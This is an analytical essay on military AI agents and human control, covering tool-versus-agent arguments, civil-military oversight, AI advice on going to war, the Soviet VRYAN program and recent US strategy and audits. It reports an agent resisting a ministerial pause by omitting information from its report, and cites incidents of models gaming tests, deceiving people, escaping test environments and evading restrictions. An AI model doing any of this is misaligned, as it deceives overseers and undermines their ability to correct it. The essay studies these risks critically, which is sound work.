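Davidovic concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably use such agents to merge sensor data and manage battles in lethal operations, now or in the foreseeable future, but considers a ban unrealistic. So Davidovic proposes that where human approval has become "window dressing", it should no longer be treated as the main safeguard. The effort should instead go into new ways of testing agents, fixed rules that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgment can be from the outcome. Davidovic does not apply this argument to all military AI, and thinks human control can still make object-recognition software for one-way attack drones safer.

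### An agent with an enemy

The argument so far doesn't require an agent to resist its users, but the claim about deception, resources and shutdown does. That claim rests on instrumental convergence, which is also behind Omohundro's warning that goal-directed systems tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, lists two more sub-goals that almost any sufficiently capable system with a goal will arrive at: protecting its objectives from change and improving its own abilities. These sub-goals are useful for most goals, so a system doesn't have to be conscious or want to dominate anyone to adopt them.

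War makes this harder to manage, because commanders want some of the same behaviour. A good plan to reopen the strait might include a feint towards the island, a stockpile of interceptors, and communications that keep working when the neighbour tries to shut them down. Developers of office software can treat all deception as a fault, but developers of a military agent have to allow it against the enemy while ruling it out against the agent's own side.

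Orders to stop are especially awkward because the neighbour has a strong incentive to forge them. An agent that obeyed every such order would be easy to defeat, so it needs a way to reject false ones, but this might also lead it to reject a real one. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, suggests borrowing cryptographic authentication from nuclear forces, so that the force acts only on genuine orders.

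Authentication would not stop an agent from influencing whether ministers order it to pause. Suppose the agent scores 1 if the strait is open within thirty days and 0 if it isn't. It estimates a 70% chance of success if it continues and 40% if ministers pause it for ceasefire talks. Preventing the pause would then raise its expected score by 0.3, and it could do so by leaving a conciliatory message from the neighbour out of its daily report. If its designers foresaw such omissions, they could penalise them by lowering the score, but the penalty would have to be more than 0.6 to deter an agent that expects ministers to catch only half of them.

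An agent with a goal and an enemy would resist a pause only if it also plans far enough ahead to foresee the pause, finds a way to prevent it, and gives the goal priority over accepting correction. A drone that looks for launchers along a coast probably meets none of these conditions. An agent in charge of a month-long campaign could meet the first two just by being good at its job. The third depends on its training, and only experiments can show how a particular model behaves.

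### Would a tool recommend becoming an agent?

Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, argues that a system built only to recommend plans could also end up as an agent. A user asks the tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with the user's resources. These include money, energy, influence and the AI itself, which may be extremely capable. The best plan for almost any goal could therefore be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the AI is, the better this plan becomes.

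This wouldn't have to be explicit in the plan. The plan might call for a copy of the software in a new agent, or turn the tool into an agent as a side effect. It might also have people consult the tool often and always follow its advice, which Armstrong considers an indirect way of making the tool an agent. At the strait, a tool could reasonably recommend that the staff ask it for a new plan every hour and carry out each one immediately.

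In the discussion below the post, one commenter objected that tools are passive, so a tool told to do a limited task and stop has no reason to create an agent that carries on. The commenter's example was Google Maps, which doesn't send drivers to Timbuktu when they ask for Tunbridge Wells. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits how long the tool runs but not what it can suggest.

A deeper objection is that such a planner is already an agent. Armstrong says the tool might be motivated to mislead people about what its plan would do, depending on its preferences. But Karnofsky's tool has no preferences about what happens after it displays its results. A system that words its advice to get a particular reaction is acting on the world, even if only through text.

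I think this objection defeats the version of the argument in which the tool deceives its user, but not the version in which the tool is honest. A tool can openly report that the fastest way to reopen the strait is to let software run the operation. It might even be right, and the commander would then have to decide whether the extra speed was worth the loss of control. Ministers can rule out such plans in advance, but only if they think to do so. The discussion also includes the more mundane worry that, even without a clever plan from the AI, people will gradually make a tool more like an agent because each change seems like a good idea at the time.

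### Do capable systems become driven?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also expect the distinction between tool and agent to break down, because training that makes AI systems more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, developers grow AI systems through training and can't make them docile just by wishing it.

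The supplement gives several examples. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. An earlier OpenAI model got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks by returning the answers that the tests checked for, and users said it sometimes hid this from them. According to the supplement, companies are also deliberately building agents because customers want them, and longer tasks require more initiative.

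The opposite view is strongest when its proponents accept that AI systems do such things. Breakthrough Journal discusses an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents communicated secretly through message boards, violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. It describes these as learned tactics and finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. On this view, a model does nothing until someone runs it, and people supply its task, access and training. When it misbehaves, they can change any of these, much as they would with other dangerous machinery. Drexler's proposal for bounded services is one way to do so.

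Armed forces can leave open whether an AI has volition, but they need to know whether restricting its task and access will keep working as it becomes more capable. The examples in the supplement show that training can produce unwanted persistence within a task, but not that a model asked only for a campaign plan would keep pursuing the campaign after delivering it. However, agents have already hacked their way past restrictions, which makes people's ability to restrict access less reassuring.

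A system can also be dangerous without being driven. If its only problem is limited capability, improving it helps. But the Center for a New American Security (2026) warns that if a targeting system has learned to select the wrong things, making it more capable may only make it better at selecting them. This would apply even to a tool that never acted by itself.

### Obedient armies and obedient AI

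States had to control powerful subordinates long before AI existed. In a November 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Theo Lipsky, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, compares that problem with controlling AI. He describes a "double alignment" problem, in which a state has to keep its army aligned with the constitution and the army's AI aligned with human aims. He considers AI the greatest challenge to American civil-military relations since the nuclear bomb. Lebanon24's *مَن يملك قرار الحرب عندما تدخل خوارزميات الشركات إلى الجيوش؟* summarises Lipsky's article in Arabic.

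In his account, armies and AI systems can both do great harm to the society they serve, and both need some independence to do their work. Outsiders find them complex and hard to monitor, and have to judge them largely by how they perform in training.

Lipsky draws on two political scientists. In 1957 Samuel Huntington proposed "objective control", a bargain in which the state gives officers professional independence and they submit fully to the constitutional order. Peter Feaver later treated the relationship between society and the army as what economists call a principal–agent problem. Society (the principal) can't see everything the army (its agent) does, so it has to set rules and incentives that keep the army working in its interest.

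AI adds a third party that isn't subject to the US Constitution in the same way. Lipsky argues that the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution is mostly about values and principles, while the American one sets firm rules and specifies who has the power to decide what. He says the Pentagon could add operating instructions based on law and military policy to existing models or, more ambitiously, work with AI companies on a code of conduct for training military models from the start.

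The comparison between an AI and a general works well for monitoring. Feaver's problem arises whenever a subordinate knows more than the person giving the orders, and a minister who can't follow an AI's reasoning is in much the same position as one who can't follow a general's. Lipsky argues that a human in the loop is not enough if that person lacks the knowledge to spot the system's errors, and he warns of "cognitive surrender", the gradual loss of the skills needed to check the system. Judging either an AI or a general by performance in training has the same weakness, because real wars are rare and unpredictable, as *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out.

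It works less well for incentives. An officer who disobeys can lose a career or go to prison. Developers can retrain or delete a model, but Lipsky himself accepts that a model can't bear moral or legal responsibility, and he wants officers to keep making the decisions that require such responsibility. In some ways AI should be easier to control, since developers can run a model through the same crisis a thousand times before deploying it, which no army can do with a general.

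The biggest difference is that an army consists of many people. Torges argues that no single mistake, hack or illegal order can cause a catastrophe in today's armed forces, because officers and soldiers are expected to use their own judgment in very narrow circumstances. If AI replaces them, one hack, one insider or one misaligned system could compromise a decisive share of the force. A perfectly obedient army of machines would meet Huntington's demand for submission but lack this safeguard, which human armies have without anyone designing it.

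Huntington's bargain also assumes a working constitutional order to submit to. Lee (2025) argues in *The Soldier in the Illiberal State is a Professional Dead End* that the American political system is in crisis and that the government regularly subverts court rulings. In that situation, "obey the constitution" is hard for an officer to follow and even harder to turn into training data. Brooks (2025) adds that the army is no longer the main institution capable of subverting democracy by force, because technology has created newer means of coercion. The automated tax agency would be outside civil-military relations.

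Lipsky considers misuse by civilian leaders. After the Second World War, Congress debated whether the army or civilians should control nuclear weapons, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission and a congressional oversight body. He proposes a similar body for military AI, with a time limit so that it doesn't develop permanent interests of its own.

Torges also considers checks on the order itself, such as requiring more than one party to commit the force, or building in refusals on narrow grounds such as illegality. Commanders have good reason to accept authentication and protection against hackers, because these keep them in control. But they often resist checks on their own orders, and such checks usually can't be introduced without their agreement.

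## Theory: should AI inform the decision to go to war?

Torges and Lipsky ask who should be able to order a force of machines to fight. Political leaders must first decide whether to fight at all, and they may soon do so with advice from AI.

*AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), by Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard, introduced a research group's work on the use of AI in decisions to go to war. Erskine and Miller described this as a largely neglected prospect. They expect AI to influence such decisions soon, because people already rely on it for so many others and states want to match their rivals.

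AI could influence the decision to go to war in two ways. An automated defence could act as an agent and start a war by itself, for instance by responding to a cyberattack or when two rival underwater drones misinterpret each other's actions. Or a decision-support system could serve as a tool, giving leaders forecasts and recommendations but leaving the choice to them. Nuclear-armed states have mostly rejected letting AI launch nuclear weapons by itself, so the more pressing question is whether AI should advise leaders.

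### Four complications

The group organises its work around four "complications", which Erskine (2025) sets out in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a policy report for the Australian government:

- AI displaces human judgment, which could upset deterrence and lead to escalation that nobody intended.
- Automation bias makes leaders less likely to use their own expertise.
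- Its reasoning is opaque, so a state may struggle to justify its war to its citizens or to other states.
- It changes the organisations that make the decision, for better or worse.

The first matters because states assume people are in charge when they interpret each other's actions. Ashley Deeks, a lawyer in the group, imagines an underwater drone that can't recognise a warning shot as a warning.

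More recent work has added detail to the fourth. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, point out that the United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and that each could bring the president a different AI assessment during a crisis. The article also reports an argument by Erskine and Jenny Davis that a state which builds AI into its deliberations may become worse at learning from foreign criticism, and so less likely to respect the norms against starting wars.

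*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, says much of the ethical anxiety about military AI is misplaced. But it also warns that fear of China could lead the US to field systems before anyone understands their limits.

### What advice could add

Without AI, leaders have a poor record of predicting how wars will go. Neil Renic, a critic of AI advice, grants in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026) that states at war have always overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the cost. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts also widely and wrongly expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly, and a government that trusted them might have told Ukraine to give in. An AI adviser that was often wrong would still be useful if it predicted somewhat better than these leaders and experts.

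AI could read far more evidence than a staff can, and find patterns across it. An official who thinks a war is a mistake may keep quiet to protect their career, but an AI system has no career to protect, and leaders can have it write the best case against every plan. Renic accepts that such systems have no grievances and are immune to groupthink. The second point seems too generous, since a model trained to please its users could easily reinforce a group's shared mistake.

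Karina Vold, a philosopher in the group, thinks AI could also help tired commanders by giving them fewer options to consider. The Royal Australian Air Force warns that narrowing the options in this way can reduce leaders' approval to a formality. Ministers could lower this risk by also asking for the rejected options, with a sentence on why each was rejected.

Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes want leaders to have "security dilemma sensibility", which means being open to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that one's own actions helped cause that fear. In the example of the strait, the neighbour may have laid its mines because it mistook a naval exercise for the start of an invasion. An AI system that compared the dates of past exercises with the neighbour's past alerts might point to this explanation when angry ministers overlook it. Wheeler and Holmes base their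 argument on thought experiments about real crises, not trials of a working system, and they still want leaders to talk to each other directly.

Leo Keay, who runs simulated nuclear crises with language models, argues in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that people ask too much of AI when they want it to predict how a war will end. Keay would instead use it to map many possible routes through a crisis and find where escalation tends to get out of control. Keay thinks refusing to do this is also risky, because nuclear strategy rests on a handful of historical crises. But simulations, however many are run, don't add to that historical evidence. They mostly show what follows from the assumptions built into them, which is useful if leaders remember that limitation.

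### A system that may only advise restraint

A more cautious proposal is to let an AI system advise against using force but never for it. Leaders would first reach their own decision, and the system would have a role only if they chose war. Its mistakes could then prevent a war but not start one.

Suppose leaders are inclined to fight ten wars, of which six would be unwise and four justified. The system advises against five of the unwise wars and one of the justified ones. If leaders always follow its advice, they fight four wars instead of ten, and only one is unwise.

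But leaders also learn something when the system doesn't object. Before they consult it, the chance that a given war is unwise is 60%. If it raises no objection, the chance falls to 25%. A hesitant leader could reasonably take this as encouragement, and a cynical one could tell the public that even a system designed to oppose wars had not opposed this one. Designers can avoid this only by making the system object to every war, and then nobody would learn anything from it.

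Restraint can also be the more dangerous choice. If the neighbour knows that the ministers' adviser always recommends waiting, it may close the strait sooner. The system's designers would also have to decide which recommendations count as restraint, since sending escorts early, for example, might prevent a war or provoke one. The rule still seems worth having for sudden decisions, where a needless attack is the main danger, but it doesn't keep the system's advice on war neutral.

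### Who answers for the war

A leader who starts a disastrous war could blame the software. Erskine calls this the risk of misplaced responsibility, in which people treat the system as if it could be responsible and feel less bound by the rules themselves. An opinion piece in Common Dreams suggests that some leaders may want AI for this reason, to be spared the judgment of history. Better AI wouldn't solve the problem, because voters and courts can't hold a system accountable, however capable it is.

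Leaders already use intelligence reports to deflect blame, though, and nobody concludes that they should stop using intelligence. Erskine wants states to declare that political and military leaders remain responsible whatever a system recommends. Mitja Sienknecht, also in the group, proposes an AI oversight body so that designated people take on responsibility that would otherwise belong to nobody, but leaders might then blame that body.

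Records may matter more than declarations. Sarah Logan notes that officials who deliberate about war leave minutes and memos that investigators can use later, and she fears that AI will replace some of these records. She suggests borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which can apportion blame without complete records. An AI system that kept every question a minister typed could leave a better record than a conversation in a corridor, provided the government couldn't delete that record.

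A related objection is that a model's reasoning can be opaque, while a state has to justify going to war with more than a model's recommendation. Often the state can give reasons that don't depend on how the model works. If the model finds an invasion force hidden in a forest, for example, the government can publish the satellite photograph. But if the model forecasts a 70% chance that a neighbour will attack next month, there is no equivalent evidence to publish, and a government that acts on the forecast may be unable to explain its decision, even internally.

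The objection about lost skill applies less to leaders, because few of them get much practice at starting wars. The analysts and diplomats who advise them are more likely to lose their skills. Davis recommends keeping "experts in the loop", meaning senior people with subject knowledge and basic technical training, and testing their competence regularly. A government could also have its analysts write their own assessment before they see the system's, but this would take time, and many governments hope to save time by using AI.

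### Speed and false confidence

Renic worries about "action bias", the tendency to do something when doing nothing would be better. Goalkeepers facing a penalty, for example, tend to dive when they could stand still. A system that keeps producing new options for a strike might encourage the same tendency in a cabinet.

Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. If a report takes an hour instead of three days, ministers gain almost three days to think, unless they fear that the enemy is also using fast analysis to prepare an attack. Benjamin Zala suggests limiting what leaders may use AI warnings for. For example, they could use a warning that missiles may be coming to move forces out of the way, but not to justify firing first.

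Forecasts of an attack are especially easy to misread. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance in any month that a neighbouring country is about to attack. A warning system detects 99% of real preparations and gives a false alarm in 1% of quiet months. Over 100,000 months, it would give 99 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so each warning has only a 9% chance of being right. A leader who heard that the system was "99% accurate" and struck first after a warning would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. If a crisis had already raised the chance of attack to 1 in 5, the same warning would be right 96% of the time.

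A well-designed system would do this calculation for the leader, probably more reliably than a tired minister. But it would still need the starting figure, which nobody knows well because surprise attacks are so rare. Erskine's second worry, the "risk of predicted permissibility", is that a precise forecast hides this kind of guess and makes a war look more clearly allowed than it is.

### VRYAN

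The Soviet Union once used a computer for something like this. From the late 1970s, Soviet leaders seemed increasingly afraid that the United States would launch a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB, their main intelligence service, ran a program called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for such an attack. The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War* dates the program to 1979 and describes it as drawing on military, political and economic indicators. Its database held more than 40,000 weighted elements, according to a US government report quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*.

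That report is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews intelligence for the White House. It explains that VRYAN measured the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. The program would warn when Soviet relative strength had fallen so far that striking first might be justified.

VRYAN therefore measured weakness, not the likelihood of an attack. A country can be much weaker than its rival for decades without the rival attacking. To infer the likelihood of an attack from weakness, VRYAN's users had to assume that the United States would strike once it was strong enough, and adding more weighted elements could not test that assumption.

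The data may have had a similar problem. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer describe how the KGB and East German intelligence worked together under Project RYaN to detect signs of a coming Western strike. Soviet officers abroad had urgent orders to look for these signs. People with such orders tend to find something to report, and a program that adds up their reports can show greater danger just because they searched harder.

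VRYAN's effect on Soviet fears is harder to determine. Business Insider says the program partly created the leaders' view of the strategic balance, and quotes the board's finding that they were "highly dependent on a computer model". A CIA historical study (1997) agrees that the fears were largely genuine, but links them to a worsening international position, the Reagan administration's tough stance and US-led naval activity. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, concludes that the war scare involved both real fear and propaganda. Soviet leaders had other reasons to worry, so VRYAN probably didn't create their fear, but its score may have made the fear harder to dispute.

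In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise to practice the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. The NATO officers in charge did not respond. The board thinks they were right but acted on instinct, since nobody had told them what a Soviet alert might mean. An automated system programmed to match the other side's alerts would have made things worse.

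American analysts also made a serious mistake, without a computer to blame. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 stated confidently that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of war. The board criticised them for settling on one strong conclusion and explaining away the facts that didn't fit. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible explanation with two figures: how likely it was, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. With invented numbers, the 1984 estimate might have looked like this:

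| Explanation of Soviet behaviour | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda to slow the US build-up | 55% | 1 | 0.55 |
| A power struggle in Moscow | 30% | 3 | 0.9 |
| Real fear of an American attack | 15% | 100 | 15 |

The least likely explanation deserves the most attention. A modern decision-support system could give advice in this form, which would be far more useful than VRYAN's warning that the balance had shifted. People would still have to choose the figures in the third column.

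### Last resort and the meaning of success

One condition for starting a war in the just war tradition, a long-running body of thought about when war is justified, is that war must be a last resort. AI can help with part of this by listing the alternatives that a government hasn't tried and estimating their chances of success. Suppose it estimates that mediation has a 20% chance of reopening the strait within three months, and that shortages would kill 200 people in the meantime. Whether the government must try mediation first is a moral question, and a more accurate estimate wouldn't answer it.

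Renic concentrates on a reasonable prospect of success, a condition that looks better suited to calculation, but the calculation depends on what success means. For Ukraine it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state, and each has a different probability. In Vietnam, American officials collected statistics such as enemy body counts but underestimated their opponents' will to fight. In Libya in 2011, a forecast of a quick NATO victory would have been correct, but the country fell apart afterwards.

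The Libyan case is a weaker argument against AI than it first appears. Ministers could require every forecast to cover the five years after the fighting, and a system might be more likely than a confident general to predict a collapse. Renic worries more that ministers may stop discussing what a just peace would be once they have a percentage in front of them. He advises keeping some "slack" in the process, meaning time for legal, moral and political argument even when it looks inefficient.

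### If the system proposes the aims

In all these cases, leaders set the goals and the system assesses whether war would achieve them. The case for AI advice is much weaker if the system also proposes goals.

Part of the reason is that nobody can check a war aim against the facts. If a system forecasts that the strait will reopen in thirty days, ministers can eventually find out whether it was right, but if it recommends occupying the neighbour's coast to keep the strait open permanently, no later event will show whether the country should have had that aim. The system can learn from history which aims states have pursued, but many of those were terrible. *The Prompt War* (2025) found that high domestic support and a high chance of victory were the best predictors of an AI model's decision to intervene abroad. A system with those priorities would tend to recommend popular wars against weak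 countries.

The forecasts also become less reliable. Suppose a system considers twenty possible aims, each with a true success chance of 50%, and its estimates are typically off by ten percentage points in either direction. By luck alone, the aim with the highest estimate will appear to have about a 69% chance. If the system recommends that aim, ministers will be too confident even though the system isn't biased towards war. Leaders who bring a single aim of their own avoid this error, though they make many others.

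A minister who asks an AI what the country should fight for, and accepts the answer, also shifts responsibility for the part of the decision that voters and legislators most need to argue about. A minister who asks only how to reopen a strait has at least chosen the purpose of the war.

Ministers might still want one kind of proposal, which is for smaller aims that the government has been too proud to consider. Renic, for example, thinks the United States needed a less grandiose vision for Vietnam. At the strait, a system might propose safe passage for merchant ships, which would meet the country's needs and which the neighbour could accept if naval exercises moved further from its coast. A government could allow proposals that shrink its aims and forbid those that add to them. But this would raise the same difficulty as advice on restraint, because a system that suggested nothing smaller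 would seem to endorse the original aim.

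## Official documents: what governments ask for and what limits they accept

In theory, armed forces have strong reasons to want drones that act alone and weaker reasons to let AI run a campaign. The US government is developing AI agents for both purposes. Its strategies, prizes and budgets commit money and make particular people responsible for results, so they are good evidence of what it wants, though poorer evidence of what it will get.

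### The US strategy of January 2026

In its AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, directed the armed forces to become "AI-first". The strategy, a memo Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January, set up seven projects. Each has one leader, reports progress monthly, and had six months to give a first demonstration. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Others cover new ways of fighting with AI, simulated combat, and access to leading AI models for three million staff.

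The wording leaves open how much these agents may do, because it covers both decision support, which is work for a tool, and executing a kill chain, which is work for an agent. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, later described a network of agents that informs commanders faster while keeping human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". That promise covers the choice of targets but not who chooses the campaign they serve.

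Of the six reasons for autonomy that theorists give, Hegseth relies mainly on fear of a rival. He calls military AI a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the game between two rival states, this amounts to claiming that the accident cost, c, is small. The public text does not estimate c, though the strategy has classified annexes. Publishing such a claim can feed a race if the rivals are in a trust dilemma, because a foreign ministry that reads the memo has more reason to expect the United States to delegate.

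Much of the memo is about removing delays. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He wants new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, under contracts that allow "any lawful use", the demand behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Whether an AI system keeps its funding will depend largely on figures for how much people use it and what it contributes. These figures are useful because a bad system will score lower if units ignore it. But a unit that rechecks a good system's work by hand may look like a slow adopter, so the measure could encourage automation bias.

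The slowness he complains about is real. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) that the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes have wasted billions since 1990 and often failed to deliver anything usable. Even carefully tested software can't protect soldiers during the years they wait for it.

NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine the military revised in April has a new chapter on the future, which suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike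 targets by itself.

These statements are compatible, since one is about the future and the other about the present. But the official was describing a practice that no US rule requires. The Pentagon has not released the revised doctrine, and the newest public version dates from 2018. The public learned of the change from Bloomberg, whose reporters saw the text.

### Commanding a fleet in plain language

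Four days after the strategy, the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that lets a commander direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) requires this "orchestrator" to turn spoken, written or touch commands into actions by vehicles from any manufacturer. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, ran the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Companies had until 25 January to apply, and any company that fails a round of tests is eliminated.

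Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the group, wanted troops to give orders in "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". At the strait, an officer might tell the fleet to keep the neighbour's fast boats in harbour until noon, stay away from the fishing grounds, and hold half the drones in reserve. The software would then work out which drone goes where, which makes it agent AI unless it shows the officer its plan first.

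The prize addresses the shortage of operators. Breaking Defense (2026) explains that the Pentagon wants any service member to be able to give these orders, instead of training a remote pilot for each vehicle. Such orders need more interpretation than a menu button, which has one meaning. "Keep the boats in harbour" could mean warning them, blocking the entrance or sinking the first one that moves. Donovan also wanted the human to understand at all times what the system is doing and why. That is hard with a fleet of a hundred vehicles, and the public notice doesn't explain how testers will check it.

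A second prize, also worth up to $100 million, is for uncrewed boats that carry attack drones. According to GovConWire's *DIU Opens $100M Challenge for Drone-Carrying Unmanned Surface Vessels*, entries need a reach of at least 200 nautical miles and at least two drones that can strike and then report the damage. Those tasks are the last two steps of the kill chain, engaging and assessing, and at that distance an enemy may well be jamming the radio link.

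### Ten projects under audit

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a rare outside look at how the Pentagon builds such systems. It surveyed officials about ten of more than 300 AI projects. The Russian newspaper AiF, apparently drawing on the same audit, describes several of them. The Army wants sensors on its future XM30 infantry vehicle to spot and track enemy drones. Special Operations Command is developing CHAOS, which would let air and sea drones from different makers operate together autonomously. The Space Force hopes to tell disguised weapons from ordinary debris in orbit.

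The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they are short of supplies and out of contact with their commanders. This suggests that jamming can matter for planning as well as for drones. A captain who is cut off may have no staff to draft a plan, and would gain a lot from software that works offline. The captain would still make the decisions, so the software would need to run locally but not to give orders.

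The survey covered risk and the Pentagon's six "responsible AI" tenets, a 2021 list that stresses oversight, verification and monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had at least begun to apply the tenets. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Six teams had identified risks in operational use.

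That last figure could easily mislead, because every system used in combat carries some risk and a team that has found none may have looked less hard. The three "don't know" answers worry me more, because a fault that appears only in the field will go unnoticed if nobody is watching for it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, however. GAO also selected the ten as case studies, so four out of ten doesn't mean that 120 of the 300 are out of line.

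The audit has stronger evidence about the oversight office, where the auditors could count posts and projects. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February and that 29 of 64 planned responsible-AI efforts were incomplete in April. Its working council stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025. Four parts of the Pentagon told the auditors that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap.

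GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both. The auditors presented these steps as a way to speed up adoption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University likewise argues that responsible AI and AI that works in operations should be the same thing. On this view, Hegseth's choice between speed and care is partly false, because a commander who trusts a well-tested system will use it sooner.

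### What was promised and what arrived

The Pentagon's Replicator program fell far short of its goal. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, promised that it would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, largely to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Pentagon planned to spend about $1 billion on it over two years. When the deadline came in August 2025, press reports put the number fielded in the hundreds. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over the work, and Defense One calls the new group essentially a rebranding of Replicator.

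The budget kept growing anyway. The request for fiscal year 2026 gave autonomy its own section for the first time, with $13.4 billion, most of it for uncrewed aircraft. Congress can still cut the request, programmes can miss their deadlines, and the money may buy ordinary remote-controlled drones, since budget headings don't separate remote control from autonomy.

Hegseth now wants to make the effort permanent. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have some of the powers of a separate military service. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* gives a target date of 1 October 2027 and notes that the command doesn't exist yet. Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the preparations (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare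 Command*).

A related study of future warfare is due in January 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, its leaders are Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich and Anduril founder Palmer Luckey. They are to identify gaps in the military's capabilities and propose solutions. Anduril sells drones and battle-management software, so Luckey has a commercial interest in which gaps they identify.

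A new command won't remove every obstacle. GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) found leadership and organisational problems in the Navy's shift from tightly grouped large ships to a mixed fleet with many uncrewed ones. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* uses autonomous drones as a case study of what slows adoption. It draws on Steckler's service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews, including some with members of Ukraine's forces. Official ambitions are therefore a poor guide to what US units have today.

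### China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain

The United States publishes more about its military AI than its rivals do, which can make it look uniquely eager. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" and named AI among the technologies changing how wars are fought. Researchers at Georgetown University read several hundred of the Chinese military's 2020 contracts for AI equipment and found purchases for uncrewed vehicles, intelligence analysis and command decisions. Contracts are better evidence than white papers because they record actual purchases, but these contracts predate modern language models.

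Ukraine created a separate military branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia followed in 2025. These decisions don't prove that either government wants machines to choose targets, since most drones in the war between them have human pilots.

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposed something closer to Agent Network, a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services by 2027, at a cost of about £1 billion. The British rules call for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. Wider British doctrine refers to meaningful human control through involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility. Allies can agree to such language and still disagree about a particular weapon, because they may differ on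 what counts as appropriate.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US limit on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which also defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". This is useful because a missile-defence gun and a drone that patrols a coast need different amounts of judgment, but it also means the directive sets no specific minimum.

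The directive's engineering requirements are more exact. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get input from an operator. Operators need clear ways to switch functions on and off, and feedback on what the system is doing.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development starts and again before the weapon reaches the troops. Exempt systems include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. Missile defence, the easiest case for autonomy, therefore goes through ordinary procurement, while a drone that hunts launchers along a coast needs both approvals.

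Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The directive is hard to reconcile with the January strategy. A weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms change so substantially that its earlier approval no longer covers it. If an autonomous weapon relied on a commercial model whose developer released a substantially different version every two months, meeting the strategy's 30-day target could require twelve senior approvals a year. Officials could treat the updates as minor, use commercial models only in software that isn't part of a weapon, or relax the directive. The Barrier Removal Board might also waive parts of the directive, since it is department policy and not a statute.

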